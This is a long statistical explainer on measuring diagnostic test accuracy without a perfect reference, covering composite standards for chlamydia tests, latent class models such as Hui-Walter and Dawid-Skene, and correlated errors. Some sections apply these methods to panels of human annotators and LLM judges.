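Evaluators of DNA- and RNA-based chlamydia tests adopted a compromise called the patient-infected-status algorithm. In its simplest form, the algorithm uses four comparator results per patient, typically from two established tests each run on two kinds of specimen, and counts the patient as infected if at least two are positive. Manufacturers have printed accuracy figures based on it in FDA-approved package inserts.

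The rule looks good if the errors in the four results are independent. With four comparators like those above, it has a sensitivity of 94.9% and a specificity of 99.8%. The index test's measured sensitivity is then 78.4% at a prevalence of 10%, but it falls to 65% at a prevalence of 1%.

Two results from the same test are also unlikely to be independent. If a test reacts to the wrong organism in a patient's urine, it may do so in the swab as well, giving the patient two positives. In the extreme case, where each test always gives the same result on both specimens, requiring two positives out of four is the same as requiring either test to be positive, so the index test's measured sensitivity at 10% prevalence is again 59.3%.

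Hadgu, whose 1996 paper had criticised discrepant analysis, tested the algorithm with colleagues in *Evaluation of screening tests for detecting Chlamydia trachomatis* (2012). In a series of simulated scenarios, none of the 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity and prevalence contained the true values. The estimates of sensitivity and specificity also changed markedly with the true prevalence. The paper recommends that evaluators stop using the algorithm to estimate sensitivity or specificity.

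Researchers continued to combine several tests into one reference, with some changes. In 2019, *Evaluation of the Performance of the Cobas CT/NG Test* counted a woman as infected only if both comparator tests were positive, so two false positives from the same test were not enough. *Multicenter Comparison of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests*, published in 2022, ran four tests on each specimen and compared each test with the majority result of the other three. This keeps each test out of its own reference, but it also gives every test a different reference. The best test is compared with three weaker ones and the worst with three better ones, so if the tests' errors are independent, the measured gap between the best and worst will tend to be too small.

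### The case for a fixed rule

*Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues, 2013) explains the advantages of composites. Anybody can see why a patient was classed as ill, another team can apply the same rule, and the calculation needs no statistical model. Naaktgeboren and colleagues advise researchers to fix the rule before the study and to publish the index test's results for every combination of component results. A reader who disagrees with the rule can then recalculate the accuracy with a different one.

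Component tests need to catch each other's mistakes, so it helps to choose tests that detect different biological features of the disease. In a study of trichomoniasis, a sexually transmitted infection, researchers counted patients as infected if either microscopy or culture was positive. Microscopy would have added nothing if it had found only infections that culture also found.

The chlamydia data may show such a benefit. If culture had no false positives and its misses were independent of the immunoassay's, culture alone would give the right sensitivity for the immunoassay. But the immunoassay detected 20 of the 23 culture-positive specimens and only four of the six that PCR alone added. We would expect this if culture and the immunoassay both tended to miss specimens with few bacteria, though six specimens are too few to tell.

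When researchers have no adequate rule for diagnosing a condition such as dementia or heart failure, they often ask a panel of experts to diagnose each patient from all the available information. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* reviewed 81 such studies. Of these, 83% left out important details of the method, such as who sat on the panel or how it reached decisions. Three quarters of the panels had three members or fewer. Only 31% of the studies withheld the index test's result from the panel, and only 21% checked whether the diagnoses were reproducible. Two studies sent patients to the full panel when several index tests disagreed, which risks the same bias as discrepant analysis.

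### Majority votes in AI evaluation

Dataset builders often have several annotators label each item and store the majority label. This is a composite reference standard with a "more than half positive" rule. If three annotators each correctly label 75% of abusive comments and 98% of the others, and they err independently, the majority label is correct for 84% of abusive comments and 99.9% of the others. The model from the earlier sections would then have a measured sensitivity of 79.1% and a specificity of 93.7%, close to its true 80% and 95%. If a single "abusive" label were enough to count a comment as abusive, the model's measured sensitivity would be 53.8%.

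Evaluators increasingly use a panel of AI judges instead of people, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority label of 100 people per item. On 1,000 items from one dataset, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli calculated that nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%.

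The best single judge scored 71.8% on that dataset, and on two others it beat the panel, 84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%. An evaluator needs some trusted labels to identify the best judge, but a modest calibration set may be more useful than eight more judges.

Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of judges:

**effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × average correlation between two judges' errors]**

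With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.39, this is 9/4.13, or about 2.2, so the average of the nine votes is about as precise as the average of 2.2 independent ones. For ten people, Kohli estimates an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8. That comparison favours people somewhat, because the reference was the majority vote of the same group, and a mistake most people made would not count as an error.

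Better models don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on MMLU's four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random, and the rate was higher for more accurate models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), three leading judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI chose the better of two responses. Each was right on 91–93% of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one judge.

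Some of this overlap may come from errors in the reference labels. When a label is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and three judges are each right on 96% of pairs and err independently. Each judge would then appear 92% accurate, and the apparent correlation between their errors would be 0.46, which is most of the correlation Hossain and colleagues measured. Under the same assumptions, the apparent correlation between the errors of one of these judges and a much weaker one would be about 0.1, and the measured figure for such pairs of judges was 0.07.

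Hossain and colleagues checked the effect of wrong labels by flipping 1% to 10% of them at random, and the average correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they ran this check on ten weaker judges, whose own mistakes far outnumber the flipped labels. Wrong labels are a less likely explanation for the correlation on their second dataset, which concerns safety. The three leading judges were 71% accurate on it, with a correlation of 0.60, and wrong labels alone would produce that only if almost a quarter of the labels were wrong. Kohli's result also held on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, with an effective number of only 2.7.

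Adding different judges can make a panel more independent without making it the most accurate. Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models (models anyone can download) to six leading ones. The effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% of the three best judges. The mixed panel did best on the safety dataset, with 71.3%.

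An evaluator who uses a panel's majority as the answer key should at least leave out the model being scored. Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the key inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same company. Also leaving out other models from the scored model's company may not be enough, because each of the three most strongly correlated pairs in Kohli's panel consisted of models from different companies. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

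Dataset builders can also publish the individual votes, as Naaktgeboren and colleagues advise. In Kohli's main dataset, the majority was right on 90.9% of the items where all nine judges agreed and on 63.1% of the others. With only the majority labels, users can't separate these two groups or check whether a model's score depends on the items where the judges disagreed.

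## Can error rates be estimated when nobody knows the truth?

Error rates can be estimated without knowing the truth if enough tests are run on the same cases and their errors are independent. Latent class analysis treats each case's true status as unobserved, or "latent", and estimates the prevalence and error rates that best explain how often the tests agree, without using any test as the reference standard.

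### The model

The simplest version has two classes, infected and uninfected. Within each class, the tests err independently, so the probability of a set of results is a product of the separate probabilities. For two tests:

P(both positive) = prevalence × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂)

For the 10,000 specimens, this is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0609, which gives the 609 specimens in the first row of the earlier table. For a negative result, 1 − Se replaces Se and Sp replaces 1 − Sp. With any number of tests, and x = 1 for a positive result and 0 for a negative one, the general formula is:

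**P(pattern) = prevalence × ∏ Seˣ(1 − Se)¹⁻ˣ + (1 − prevalence) × ∏ (1 − Sp)ˣSp¹⁻ˣ**

Each ∏ multiplies the terms for all the tests. The likelihood of a set of values for the prevalence and error rates is the probability of the observed counts if those values were true. Apart from a constant, its logarithm is

**log-likelihood = sum over all patterns of [count × log P(pattern)]**

With several populations, each has its own prevalence, and the total log-likelihood is the sum over populations. The maximum likelihood estimates are the parameter values that maximize this total.

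### Counting equations and unknowns

Two tests sort the specimens into a table with four cells. The four proportions add up to one, so the table gives only three equations for five unknowns: the prevalence and two error rates for each test.

As a result, very different values can fit the same table. Suppose 19.1% of the 10,000 specimens were infected instead of 10%, neither test gave any false positives, and their sensitivities were 65.5% and 48.7%. The expected counts would again be 609, 641, 321 and 8,429. The Staquet correction avoids this problem by treating two of the five values, the reference's sensitivity and specificity, as known.

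With T tests and P populations, there are 2ᵀ − 1 equations per population. If the tests have the same error rates everywhere, there are 2T error rates and P prevalences to estimate. A solution therefore requires

**(2ᵀ − 1) × P ≥ 2T + P**

| Tests | Populations | Equations | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 9 |

Estimating error rates requires three tests in one population or two tests in two populations. A single test is never enough, because each new population adds one unknown along with one equation.

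Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution. Jones, Johnson and colleagues (2010) credit Leo Goodman with showing this in 1974, but say in *Identifiability of Models for Multiple Diagnostic Testing* that many researchers believe otherwise. For example, using two tests in two populations gives six equations, but if the prevalence is the same in both, the second three repeat the first three. Similarly, adding a coin toss as a third test in one population gives seven equations and seven unknowns, but the coin toss provides no information about the infection. Statisticians call a model identifiable if only one set of values fits the expected data.

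### Two tests in two populations

Hui and Walter solved the case of two tests and two populations in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980). Suppose the laboratory runs the same two tests on another 10,000 specimens from a population where half are infected. Both tests are positive on 3,005, only the index test on 1,245, only the reference on 845, and neither on 4,905.

Two facts are enough to recover all six unknowns. The first, which also underlies the Rogan-Gladen estimator, is that a test's positive rate rises in a straight line with prevalence:

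positive rate = (1 − Sp) + prevalence × J

The second concerns the covariance of the two tests' results, which is the share of specimens positive on both minus the product of the two positive rates. If the errors are independent, the tests' results are related only because both respond to the infection, and

covariance = prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × J₁ × J₂

This follows from multiplying out the formula for P(both positive) and subtracting the product of the two positive rates. The counts give these figures:

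| | Population 1 | Population 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index test positive | 0.125 | 0.425 | 0.300 |
| Reference positive | 0.093 | 0.385 | 0.292 |
| Both positive | 0.0609 | 0.3005 | |
| Covariance | 0.049275 | 0.136875 | |

Call the two prevalences p₁ and p₂, and let d = p₂ − p₁. By the first fact, 0.300 = d × J₁ and 0.292 = d × J₂. Multiplying these gives d² × J₁ × J₂ = 0.0876. Dividing each covariance by 0.0876 removes both J values:

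p₁(1 − p₁) / d² = 0.5625

p₂(1 − p₂) / d² = 1.5625

The difference between these two lines is exactly 1, so p₂(1 − p₂) − p₁(1 − p₁) = d². The left side equals d × (1 − p₁ − p₂), so 1 − p₁ − p₂ = d. Because d also equals p₂ − p₁, it follows that p₂ = 0.5. (With other counts the difference would not be 1, and the last steps would take a little more algebra.) The second line then gives d² = 0.25/1.5625 = 0.16, so d is 0.4 or −0.4.

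With d = 0.4, p₁ is 0.1. The index test's J is 0.300/0.4 = 0.75 and the reference's is 0.292/0.4 = 0.73. The index test's false-positive rate is 0.125 − 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.05, so its specificity is 95% and its sensitivity is 0.05 + 0.75 = 80%. The reference's false-positive rate is 0.093 − 0.073 = 0.02, so its specificity is 98% and its sensitivity is 75%. These estimates equal the true values, although the calculation didn't use any specimen's true infection status.

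### The mirror solution

The other root, d = −0.4, also fits the data perfectly. It gives population 1 a prevalence of 90%, the index test a sensitivity of 5% and a specificity of 20%, and the reference test a sensitivity of 2% and a specificity of 25%. This solution is the same as the first, but with the labels "infected" and "uninfected" swapped, which statisticians call label switching. The model separates two groups that test positive at different rates, and researchers have to decide which group is infected.

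Requiring J to be above 0 removes the mirror solution, because both J values are negative in that solution. This assumes that a test is positive more often in infected people than in uninfected ones. Hui and Walter impose the condition on the established test and consider it reasonable for any test of practical value. If the condition holds for one test, the covariance shows whether it holds for the other.

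### What the two populations must have in common

The calculation works only if prevalence differs between the populations, and its estimates are much more precise if the difference is large. If only 12% of population 2 were infected, the index test's positive rate would be 1.5 points higher than in population 1. Even with 10,000 specimens from each population, the 95% confidence interval for that 1.5-point difference would run from about 0.6 to 2.4 points.

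The tests must also be equally accurate in both populations. This may not be true if, for example, population 2 comes from a specialist clinic whose patients have more severe infections. Suppose the index test's sensitivity is 80% in population 1 and 90% in population 2, and the reference's is 75% and 85%. The Hui-Walter solution then gives a sensitivity of 91% for the index test, higher than its true value in either population, and a prevalence of 7.5% in population 1 instead of the true 10%.

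Researchers couldn't detect this from the counts, because with six equations and six unknowns, the estimates reproduce both tables exactly whether or not the assumptions are true.

Hui and Walter's example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in a school district in the southern United States and a state sanatorium in Missouri. The estimated prevalences were 2.7% and 71.7%, respectively. The Mantoux test missed an estimated 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. In 362 sanatorium patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by culture, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%, respectively.

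The agreement is good, but the 362 patients came from the same sanatorium study as the second population, and the comparison doesn't check specificity. The independence assumption is also questionable, because both tests were skin tests on the arm. Hui and Walter consider it reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test.

With prevalences this far apart, a much simpler method gives almost the same answer. An evaluator can treat the Mantoux test as perfect, then estimate the Tine test's false-positive rate from the schools and its false-negative rate from the sanatorium. This gives 1.7% and 3.4%, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% from the model. The Hui-Walter method is more useful when no population has a prevalence near 0% or 100%.

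### Three readers and the EM algorithm

With three tests, error rates can be estimated from a single population. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) gives the example of three experienced readers who independently examined the chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills for pleural thickening, a scarring of the membrane around the lungs. All three readers found it in 34 men, exactly two of them in 42, only one in 103, and none in 1,513.

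Researchers usually find the maximum likelihood estimates for such data by computer, often with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. The algorithm uses the current estimates of prevalence and error rates to calculate each man's probability of having the condition. It then recalculates the prevalence and error rates, counting a man with a probability of 10% as one tenth of a case and nine tenths of a non-case. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

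The majority opinion is a convenient starting point. At least two readers found thickening in 76 men, and the first reader found it in 65 of these, an initial sensitivity of 85.5%. These are some of the values as the algorithm proceeds:

| | Majority opinion | After one round | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with pleural thickening | 76 | 80 | 92 |
| First reader's sensitivity | 85.5% | 82.6% | 76.5% |
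| Probability for a man whom only the third reader called positive | 0% | 10% | 28% |

The majority opinion overstates the readers' accuracy because each reader's own vote counts towards it. According to the final estimates, it also misses almost a fifth of the men with the condition. The second reader is less accurate than the other two, with an estimated sensitivity of 64% and specificity of 96.5%, so a man whom only this reader called positive has just a 6% probability of having the condition. A majority vote classifies both him and the man in the last row as negative.

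These estimates are quite uncertain. The first reader's sensitivity has a standard error of 11 points, because only about 92 of the 1,692 men have the condition. The model also has seven equations and seven unknowns, so it fits the counts exactly and can't be tested against them. A fourth reader would give six more equations than unknowns, enough to test the model's fit. Walter and Irwig suggest using three to five readers.

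Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, applied this approach to observers who choose among more than two categories. They studied five anaesthetists who rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. Each observer gets a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often the observer gives each answer for each true category. The probability that a case belongs to a category is proportional to

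**share of cases in that category × product of each observer's probability of giving the observed answer for that category**

Dawid and Skene describe EM as a "slow but sure" way to find the estimates. With two categories, their model is the same as the one above. With four categories, there are 12 error rates to estimate per observer instead of two, so more cases are needed. A confusion matrix, like sensitivity and specificity, makes little sense for the letters A to D in a multiple-choice test.

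### When the data are not enough

Sometimes researchers have only two tests and one population. Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal (1995), in *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests*, supplied the missing information from expert opinion. Their data came from 162 Cambodian refugees who arrived in Montreal in 1982 and 1983. Each had a microscopic stool examination and a blood test for antibodies to detect *Strongyloides*, a parasitic worm. The stool examination was positive in 25% and the blood test in 77%. Both were positive in 38 people, only the blood test in 87, only the stool examination in two, and neither in 35.

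These counts are compatible with very different prevalences. Suppose the stool examination never gives a false positive. The blood test was positive in 38 of the 40 people whose stools contained the worm, so its sensitivity is 95%. If its specificity is 100%, the prevalence is 81%, but if its specificity is 50%, the prevalence is 60%. Both combinations reproduce the table exactly, so testing more refugees would not help to choose between them. *Bayesian sample size for diagnostic test studies* (Dendukuri, Bélisle and Joseph, 2010) describes a similar problem in surveys with a single imperfect test, where even an infinite sample is sometimes insufficient.

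Joseph and colleagues therefore asked a panel of experts in tropical diseases for a plausible range for each error rate. They turned each range into a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is before anyone looks at the data. For the prevalence, they used a prior that made all values from 0% to 100% equally plausible. Bayes' theorem then combines the priors with the likelihood to give a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is given the data.

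To calculate the posterior, they used the Gibbs sampler, a method that resembles EM but draws random values instead of calculating averages. It first draws the number of infected people in each cell of the table, given the current error rates and prevalence. Then it draws new error rates and a new prevalence, given those numbers. After many repetitions, the drawn values show the posterior distribution. These were the results:

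| | Prior 95% range | Posterior median | Posterior 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 3–98% | 76% | 52–91% |
| Sensitivity of stool examination | 7–47% | 31% | 22–44% |
| Specificity of stool examination | 89–99% | 96% | 91–99% |
| Sensitivity of blood test | 63–92% | 89% | 80–95% |
| Specificity of blood test | 31–96% | 67% | 36–95% |

The data greatly narrowed the range for prevalence but barely narrowed the range for the blood test's specificity. For the stool examination's specificity, the prior carried as much weight as a study of 75 uninfected people, while the survey probably included only about 39. The posterior for that specificity therefore reflects mostly what the experts already believed. Someone with a different prior could get a different prevalence estimate from the same 162 people.

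Taking an error rate as exactly known is an extreme kind of prior, with all the probability on one value.

### How medical researchers use it

The use of latent class models in diagnostic studies increased sharply in the decade before 2014, according to *Latent Class Models in Diagnostic Studies When There is No Reference Standard* (2014), a systematic review of 64 studies. Of these studies, 59% were about infectious diseases, 61% assumed that the tests' errors were independent, and 28% reported nothing that would let readers check the model's assumptions or performance.

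The 2019 review by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cites 22 clinical applications of Bayesian latent class models, 13 of latent class models without priors, 9 of composite reference standards, and 4 of discrepant analysis.

In recent studies, researchers still choose the design by counting equations. *Evaluating diagnostic accuracies of Panbio™ test and RT-PCR* assessed two Covid-19 tests in Addis Ababa and treated the patients of four health facilities as four populations, which gives 12 equations for eight unknowns. The researchers assumed that each test was equally accurate at all four facilities, which would be doubtful if some facilities saw more patients with symptoms than others. They also fitted separate models for patients with and without symptoms.

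A 2025 study of typhoid in Nairobi, *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients*, used three tests because it had only one population. The researchers considered the tests' errors independent because the tests have different targets. However, two of the three detect antibodies, so both could miss a patient who hasn't produced any yet.

*Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records*, also from 2025, applied the method to computer programs instead of laboratory tests. Four algorithms searched hospital records for signs of pneumonia, such as diagnostic codes or radiology results. Four algorithms give 15 equations, and there are only nine unknowns if their errors are independent, so the researchers could also fit models in which some pairs of algorithms shared errors.

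### AI judges without an answer key

The same model can estimate the error rates of AI judges when no human has graded the answers. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), a Dawid-Skene model estimates a confusion matrix for each judge from pass-or-fail verdicts alone. It decides which class is "correct" by choosing the labelling that agrees better with the majority of the judges. The study uses the model to find answers whose grades are doubtful, and swapping the labels would not change which answers it finds, because probabilities of 90% and 10% are equally uncertain. The model assumes that the judges err independently. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) consider this assumption often false for AI judges.

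The EM algorithm doesn't remove the need for enough judges. With two classifiers and one population, there are fewer equations than unknowns, however many categories there are. EM will still produce an answer, but that answer can depend heavily on the starting values. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), for example, used a Dawid-Skene model to combine the labels of two language models that classified code comments. The study took its starting values from 400 comments labelled by humans and added weak priors that favour accurate classifiers.

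Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, checked estimates of this kind against human labels. Seven open-weight models judged whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. Each judge graded each of 250 answers ten times, with three prompts, one of which left out the reference answer. The answers came from two sets, one easier and one harder, so there were 42 combinations of judge, prompt and set.

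Here, the repeated verdicts of one judge play the part of several tests. All the verdicts have the same error rates, so there are only three unknowns, and three independent verdicts per answer are enough in theory. Repeated verdicts are in fact strongly correlated, so Zhang and Martinez added a parameter for the correlation, which raises the minimum to five. They fitted the model without human labels and then compared its estimates with those labels:

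| Judge's J | Combinations | Average error in the share of correct answers | Average error in the judge's total error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 14 | 33.5 points | 62.0 points |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 5 | 12.0 points | 16.1 points |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 13 | 4.6 points | 10.5 points |
| Above 0.8 | 10 | 2.7 points | 10.1 points |

The total error rate is the false-positive rate plus the false-negative rate, or 1 − J. For the best judges, the model estimated the share of correct answers well. But a judge with a J above 0.8 has a total error rate below 20 points, so an average error of 10 points in estimating that rate is large. An evaluator with a good judge could use such a model to estimate the share of correct answers, but not to measure the judge's own error rates precisely.

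In seven of the combinations, J was zero or negative, so the judge passed incorrect answers at least as often as correct ones. All seven used the harder set and the prompt without the reference answer. The model assumed that J was above 0, so it tended to rank incorrect answers above correct ones. An evaluator with only the verdicts couldn't have noticed, because a judge with a negative J produces the same pattern of verdicts as a good judge with the classes swapped.

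A few human labels resolve this ambiguity, so the model no longer needs to assume that J is positive. When Zhang and Martinez gave the model the true status of 10% of the answers, its average error in estimating the share of correct answers fell from 27.3 to 4.0 points in those seven combinations, and from 12.2 to 2.7 points in the others. They had chosen the 10% to contain nearly the same share of correct answers as the whole set, so a random sample of labels would help less. The labels didn't make the model better at identifying which of the other answers were correct. If a judge passes correct and incorrect answers at almost the same rate, its verdicts provide little information about whether an unlabelled answer is correct.

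## What happens when the tests share their errors?

If two tests tend to miss the same infections, a latent class model that assumes independent errors usually makes both look more accurate than they are. The model can fit the data perfectly even when its estimates are wrong. The problem is severe when an evaluator asks one AI judge the same question several times.

### Specimens that are hard for both tests

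Tests often share errors because they have a similar biological basis or because they both miss mild cases. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, point out that when several tests detect the same substance, the amount in the sample affects all their results. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, give the example of stool examination, in which a technician sees parasites more easily if the patient is heavily infected.

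To see how this happens in the example of the index test and the reference, suppose a fifth of the infected specimens contain few bacteria. The index test detects 30% of these and 92.5% of the other infected specimens, while the reference detects 35% and 85%. Their overall sensitivities are still 80% and 75%. Assume that errors are independent within each group. Of 1,000 infected specimens, both tests then miss 91 of the 200 with few bacteria and 9 of the other 800. The total is 100 shared misses, compared with 50 if errors were independent across all infected specimens, which gives a covariance of 0.05 among the infected.

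### A perfect fit with the wrong estimates

Now apply the Hui-Walter solution, which assumes independence, to the two populations from the previous section, with this covariance added. In the population with 10% infected, both tests are positive on 659 specimens instead of 609. In the population with 50% infected, the number rises from 3,005 to 3,255. Each test's total number of positives stays the same. These are the results:

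| | True value | Hui-Walter estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of index test | 80% | 86.8% |
| Sensitivity of reference | 75% | 81.7% |
| Specificity of index test | 95% | 95% |
| Specificity of reference | 98% | 98% |
| Prevalence in population 1 | 10% | 9.2% |
| Prevalence in population 2 | 50% | 45.8% |

The Hui-Walter solution attributes all the covariance between the tests to the infection, so the extra covariance raises the estimated J of both. When only infected specimens have shared errors, and the covariance is the same in both populations, the algebra gives

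**estimated J = true J × [1 + covariance / (J₁ × J₂)]**

The factor here is 1 + 0.05/(0.75 × 0.73), or 1.091. The estimated prevalence is the true prevalence divided by the same factor. In effect, the model counts 84 of the 1,000 infected specimens in population 1 as uninfected, and both tests are negative on about 78 of those.

The wrong estimates reproduce both tables exactly, so no goodness-of-fit check can detect the problem. More populations wouldn't help either, even though a third would give nine equations for seven unknowns, leaving two extra equations for checking the fit. If 30% of the third population's specimens were infected and the covariance was again 0.05, the same wrong error rates would fit its table exactly too, with an estimated prevalence of 27.5%.

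A simulation study, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found that wrongly assuming that tests' errors are independent is much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect. The example mostly fits this finding. Measuring the index test directly against the reference in population 2 would give a specificity of 84%, which is 11 points too low, while the model's estimate is correct. The measured sensitivity would be 85%, slightly closer to the truth than the model's estimate.

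### Three hearing tests with a known truth

Pepe and Janes show a much worse case with real data. Three tests for hearing impairment had been run on 666 subjects whose true status was also known. They fitted the independence model without using the true status and then compared:

| | Latent class estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 54% | 42% |
| Test 1: sensitivity, specificity | 84%, 87% | 66%, 60% |
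| Test 2: sensitivity, specificity | 76%, 87% | 63%, 64% |
| Test 3: sensitivity, specificity | 90%, 69% | 75%, 46% |

For the 207 subjects who were positive on all three tests, the model gave a 99% probability of impairment, but only 63% were impaired. Of the 162 who were negative on all three, 23% were impaired, compared with a predicted 1%.

Pepe and Janes derived formulas that explain where such estimates come from. With three tests, their result for the accuracy of test 1 is equivalent to

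**J₁ = √{cov₁₂ × cov₁₃ / [cov₂₃ × prevalence × (1 − prevalence)]}**

where cov₁₂ is the covariance between the results of tests 1 and 2 among all subjects. A test gets a high J if its results vary closely with those of the other two. For test 1, the formula gives 0.71, but its true J is 0.26. From the true values, one can calculate that impairment itself accounts for only about 15% of the covariance between tests 1 and 2. The other 85% comes from errors that the two tests share, and the model counts all of it as evidence of accuracy.

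As with the three X-ray readers, the test results alone can't show whether the errors are independent. Pepe and Janes could check this only because they knew the true status of each case.

### Adding shared errors to the model

A natural remedy is to include the covariances as extra unknowns. In what Dendukuri and Joseph call the fixed effects model, the probability that both tests are positive becomes

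P(both positive) = prevalence × (Se₁ × Se₂ + covariance among infected) + (1 − prevalence) × [(1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) + covariance among uninfected]

The other three cells change in the same way, except that the covariance terms are subtracted in the two cells where the tests disagree. Dendukuri and Joseph restrict both covariances to zero or above, since positive dependence is the usual case. According to *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, simple expressions for the covariance limits that keep every probability between 0 and 1 are rarely available for more than two tests.

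Their random effects model represents the cause of the shared errors instead. Each patient has an "intensity", such as the severity of the illness, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A test's result depends on it:

**P(test positive) = Φ(a + b × intensity)**

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Each test has its own a and b for infected patients and another pair for uninfected ones. If every b is zero, the errors are independent. If b is 1 and a is 1.19, the test detects 88% of infections of average intensity, 58% of those one standard deviation below average and 99% of those one standard deviation above. Its overall sensitivity is 80%. If the reference depends on intensity just as strongly, the covariance is again about 0.05.

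Both versions need more information than the tests usually provide. Two tests in two populations give six equations, and the two covariances raise the number of unknowns from six to eight. Even if researchers knew that only infected specimens had shared errors, there would still be seven unknowns. In the example, a covariance of zero fits both tables with an index test sensitivity of 86.8%. The tables also fit if all the specimens in population 2 are infected and the sensitivity is 42.5%. Every sensitivity between these two fits equally well, each with its own covariance.

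Dendukuri and Joseph therefore supply prior distributions for the unknowns, as Joseph and colleagues had done in their study of Cambodian refugees. The method corrects for dependence between the tests if researchers know its degree precisely, but otherwise it usually produces a wider interval. As in the refugee study, a larger sample wouldn't remove the influence of the priors.

The difficulty remains when researchers use more tests. Four tests in one population give 15 equations for nine unknowns under independence. The tests form six pairs, and including a covariance for each pair in both infected and uninfected patients adds 12 unknowns, for a total of 21, which is more than 15 equations can determine. Researchers therefore have to decide which tests share errors and leave out the other covariances. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent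 Class Analysis*, developed an algorithm to limit the number of extra terms for this reason.

### Can the data show which tests share errors?

Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that a wrong assumption about the dependence between tests can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. With a small number of tests, comparing how well the models fit may not reveal which assumption is right. Two researchers could therefore apply different dependence models to the same data, find that both fit well, and report different accuracy for the same test. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that the two main forms of dependence are typically very difficult to tell apart with ten tests or fewer, and few studies have as many as ten.

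Researchers often start with the independence model and add covariances only if that model fits badly. *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research* (van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues, 2016) tested this approach on simulated data based on three real studies. At the sample sizes typical of diagnostic studies, goodness-of-fit tests often failed to detect violations of independence large enough to matter.

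Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 1,000 data sets for each of 504 combinations of accuracy, prevalence, dependence and sample size. Each data set had four tests, and only tests 1 and 2 shared errors, among the infected. The independence model overestimated the sensitivities of these two tests by a median of 9 percentage points, and in some cases by 40. Its 95% intervals contained the true sensitivities only about 18% of the time.

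A common check compares the observed correlation between each pair of tests with the correlation that the fitted model predicts. It detected a problem in 74% of the data sets, and in 59% of those with 500 patients. But it flagged tests 1 and 2 in only 12% of the data sets, and tests 3 and 4, whose errors were independent, in 65%. With 5,000 patients, these figures rose to 17% and 80%.

The check tends to flag the wrong pair because the fitted model adjusts to the pair that agrees most. In one scenario, all four tests had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and half the patients were infected. Tests 1 and 2 agreed on 87% of patients because of their shared errors, while every other pair agreed on 82%. The fitted model predicted 86% agreement for tests 1 and 2 but only 79% for tests 3 and 4. A researcher who followed the check would therefore add a covariance for tests 3 and 4 and leave out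 the one needed for tests 1 and 2. The check worked in some scenarios where tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than the other two, but in the clearest of these the independence model's estimates were unbiased anyway.

The choice between models therefore depends mainly on knowledge of how the tests work. Okkaoglu and colleagues consider it ideal to use that knowledge to specify the dependence in advance, though this isn't always feasible.

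### What do the estimates measure?

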